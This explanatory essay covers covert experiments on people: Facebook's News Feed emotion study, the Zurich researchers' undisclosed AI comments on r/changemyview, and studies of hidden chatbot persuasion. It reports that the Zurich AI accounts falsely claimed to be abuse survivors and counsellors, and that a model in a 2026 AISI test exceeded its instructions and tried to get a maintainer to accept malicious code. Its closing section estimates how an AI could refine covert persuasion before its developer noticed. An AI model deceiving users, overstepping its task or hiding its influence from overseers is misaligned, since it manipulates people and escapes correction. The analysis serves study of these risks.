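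The host knows far more than its users. If it runs the test itself, it has a record of who saw which version. If an outsider runs the test, the host still has records of accounts, payments and traffic, and can look for patterns that no single user could see. A chatbot's developer is usually the host of its conversations. A model that tried different approaches on thousands of users would leave the developer with thousands of transcripts, but someone would have to read them and know what to look for. OpenAI, for example, had plenty of data on its flattering GPT-4o update and still released it.

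The public normally learns of an experiment only if the host or the experimenter reveals it, as happened in two of the best-known cases.

### Facebook's News Feed

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the selection of friends' posts that 689,003 people saw. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the experiment, which tested whether people pick up emotions from what their friends write.

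Facebook's software already chose which posts to put in each person's News Feed, since there were too many to read. For the experiment, it classed a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word and negative if it contained at least one negative word. One group saw fewer positive posts. Each time someone in this group loaded the feed, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the person. Another group saw fewer negative posts. Both groups had a separate comparison group, which lost a similar number of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in people's own posts.

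People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand, and slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction by similar amounts. Participants wrote roughly 200 words each that week, so the first group's drop was about one positive word for every five people. Someone who compared one person from that group with one from its comparison group, and guessed which was which from their use of positive words, would be right 50.6% of the time.

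Nobody could have noticed an effect that small in themselves or in a friend. Facebook could measure it because it had about 155,000 people in each group. The experiment shows that a host can have a tiny influence on people without their knowledge. Word counts are also only a proxy for mood, and people may have just matched the tone of what they read.

The study became public in June 2014, nearly two and a half years later, when the researchers published it in the journal *PNAS*. They wrote that users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where two of them worked, had decided that its rules on human research didn't apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. In July the journal's editor, Verma, wrote *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, which defended publishing the study but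 raised the concern that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of getting informed consent and letting people opt out.

### AI comments on a debate forum

On r/changemyview, a Reddit debate forum with about 3.8 million members, people who post an opinion can award a "delta" to a reply that changes it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI to reply to 1,061 posts. They describe the experiment in *Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract that doesn't name them.

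The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For a generic reply, the models got only the post. For a personalised one, they also got the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's past comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each reply, the AI wrote 16 drafts, a model picked the best, and a researcher checked it before it went up.

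| Reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% |
| Generic | 17% |
| From the model trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Human comments, for comparison | 3% |

The model that had learned from successful comments did worst. Similarly, copying successful dialogues had barely helped in the *Levers* study. With about 160 usable posts of each kind, a gap as large as the one between 17% and 9% would occur by chance about one time in 25.

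The comparison with people favours the AI. The researchers discarded posts that had later disappeared, which left only 478 of the 1,061. The 3% figure for humans covers all their direct replies, including careless ones, whereas the AI posted only the best of 16 drafts. According to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*, the AI accounts made more than 1,700 comments in all and falsely claimed to be a sexual assault survivor and a domestic violence counsellor, among others. Humans who invented a life story for every argument might also have earned more deltas than usual.

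The researchers report that nobody on the forum ever raised the concern that an AI might be writing the comments. The people arguing with the accounts apparently took them for human, but Reddit had acted against some of them. In a post called *META*, the forum's volunteer moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) list 13 accounts that were still active and say that Reddit had already removed others for breaking its terms of service. The removals may have had nothing to do with AI or persuasion.

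The moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them as a planned step in the study. The moderators complained to the university and told the forum's members in late April. Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" (Ho, 2025). The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and its ethics commission promised to scrutinize such studies more strictly and consult communities beforehand. It had no legal power to stop publication and argued at first that the findings were too important to suppress. The researchers later decided not to publish.

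The researchers had argued that telling people about the AI would have made the study impossible. The moderators said they would have refused permission, and that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum without experimenting on anyone. This doesn't fully answer the researchers' argument, because an old copy can't show how a poster would have responded to a reply that nobody sent. But Hackenburg and colleagues have since measured changes of opinion in people who had agreed to take part in research.

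The moderators also say that the ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without asking it again. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, who was more worried about the forum itself, since people might no longer trust that they were arguing with other people. If she is right, covert experiments can destroy the trust they depend on.

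### How many experiments stay hidden

Both of these cases became public because the researchers reported them, so they don't show how many others went unreported. Advertisers, governments and AIs with their own aims don't share academics' need to publish. Covert experiments are not rare. According to *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research*, political scientists have run field experiments without asking for consent since at least the mid-1920s, when one sent voter registration information to randomly chosen districts of Chicago.

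Ecologists have a method for estimating the size of animal populations they can't count in full, and it could in principle apply to covert operations. If a platform finds 40 operations in a year, outside investigators independently find 30, and 12 are on both lists, then the platform has found 40% of the investigators' operations. If it also found 40% of all operations, there were about 100, and 42 of them escaped both searches. But clumsy operations are easier for everyone to find, so the lists would overlap too much and the estimate would be too low. The estimate would also leave out any operations that neither search could detect.

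Companies and governments do find some undisclosed operations. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several from the past year. People linked to governments used AI to invent identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies, extremist groups used it to recruit on a larger scale, and influence operations used it to produce content quickly in many languages. AISI cautions that such examples don't show how effective the influence was. Producing a lot of content also doesn't show that it reached an audience.

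One incident in the institute's own testing is closer to the case of an AI acting for itself. In the summer of 2026, a model assigned a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its instructions. Among other things, it tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project, a real person, to accept malicious code. The institute was in the position of the host.

### Why people object to experiments

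Public anger about an experiment is not a reliable guide to how much harm it did. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people. Each person read about a leader, such as the head of an organisation, who pursued a goal in one of three ways: introducing policy A for everyone, introducing policy B for everyone, or testing A against B before choosing. People often found either policy acceptable but disapproved of the test. This seems inconsistent, because everyone in the test gets a policy that people would have accepted, and the leader finds out which is better.

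Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, disputed the statistics, arguing that people dislike an experiment no more than they dislike its worst condition. In an extreme example, half of the participants rate policy A as 5 out of 5 and policy B as 1, and the other half do the reverse. Both policies then average 3. If everyone judges the experiment by the policy they like less, it averages 1, so it looks much less popular than either policy even though nobody objects to experimenting as such. Dietvorst and colleagues reanalysed seven of the nine scenarios, correcting for this problem, and the aversion disappeared in all seven.

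To settle this, researchers need to ask the same person about A, B and the test. *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by Meyer's group, concludes that people can object to a test even when they approve of both policies in it. The aversion therefore seems to be real, though probably less common than the original averages suggested.

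Some of the objections to Facebook's study may have been of this kind. Facebook already chose which posts people saw and could have shown everyone fewer sad posts without publishing anything. The Zurich case is different, because the forum banned undisclosed AI comments and its members would presumably have objected to any of the three kinds of reply on its own.

If people dislike tests more than untested changes, a company that reveals its tests gets more criticism than one that keeps quiet about them. The companies with the most practice at influencing people then have a reason to say little about their tests, even harmless ones.

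### What the rules require

The main US rules on consent, known as the Common Rule, apply to research that the federal government conducts or supports, and many universities and journals also apply them to other research. Verma points out that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow them. The people with the largest audiences and the best records therefore have the weakest obligation to ask for consent.

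European law regulates manipulation more strictly than it regulates experiments on users. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The Act also requires companies to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to keep a public archive of the advertisements they carry, including who paid for each one and how many people it reached. Outsiders can sometimes use these archives to find two versions of the same advertisement. Neither law has a general requirement to tell users that they are in an ordinary A/B test, and there is no public archive of the replies that chatbots give in private.

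Telling people that they are talking to an AI may not protect them much from being persuaded. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and were persuaded more. The topics were trivial, and people may argue harder about politics. But *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (AIhub, 2026) describes two studies in which every participant knew they were talking to an AI, and it still changed voters' minds.

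### Whether hidden influence is also strong

Someone who wants to practise persuasion in secret would want influence that people neither notice nor resist, but the best test so far suggests that such influence is weak. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

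The eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, so chance alone could well have produced the smaller shift, but it could not have hidden one anywhere near as large as the open conversation's.

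The difference is probably mainly due to how few chances the hidden persuader had. People use chatbots to write emails and fix code, and most of them seldom bring up economic policy. When somebody did, the chatbot could slip in only as much argument as fit the conversation, whereas the open persuader could spend the whole conversation on the subject and answer every objection. Fading may also have contributed, since the effect of an argument made in the second week had a long time to wear off before the end of the eighth.

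The average may therefore hide a stronger effect on a few people. If the subject came up for only one user in ten, a 1-point average would mean a 10-point effect on those users. That wouldn't help a persuader who needs to change the other users' minds on the same policy, but the stronger effect matters for subjects that come up more often. Whether to follow the chatbot's advice comes up in nearly every conversation, so a model that encouraged people to rely on it more would have far more opportunities to influence them than one that promoted opinions about taxes. The experiment doesn't test that kind of influence.

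A chatbot that isn't trying to persuade anyone seems to have even less influence. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models instructed to argue for a side had a large and statistically significant effect on people's answers. Models that just gave information had no detectable effect, and the experiment was large enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided beforehand was worth caring about.

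Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. In their figures, open persuasion has an effect of 21 points on users who have the conversation, while hidden persuasion has an effect of 1 point on every user. The open approach therefore changes more minds if more than about 5% of users are willing to have the conversation. If the 1-point effect is real, a company with 100 million users could still change a million minds with the hidden approach, and some elections are decided by fewer votes than that.

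Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI persuasion is working outside experiments, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can now use models that out-persuade expert humans. This is a good argument against large effects, which would be hard to miss in polls or election results, but a weak one against an effect of 1 point, which ordinary polls would not detect.

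### What a hidden persuader could learn

Small effects also make it hard to improve by trial and error. Suppose users start out evenly split on the policy, and one way of quietly arguing moves 1% of them while another moves 1.5%. Telling the two apart reliably would take about 157,000 people per version, as it did for the campaign's advertisements. Each round would take eight weeks, so there would be about six rounds a year. Only somebody with a very large audience could learn this way, and that is nearly always the host or somebody the host can watch.

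The Zurich experiment shows how long an outsider might need to learn by trial and error. Personalised replies earned deltas 18.0% of the time and generic ones 16.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, the researchers would have needed about 16,000 posts of each kind. They got about 160 of each in four months, so collecting enough would have taken more than 30 years.

Large differences between approaches are much easier to discover in secret than small ones. If one approach works half the time and another works a third of the time, about 140 attempts at each are usually enough to show which is better. An AI that began with poor methods could therefore make some progress before it attracted much attention. Finer improvements would require trials on many more people, which would give its developer, or anyone else with the records, a much better chance of noticing.
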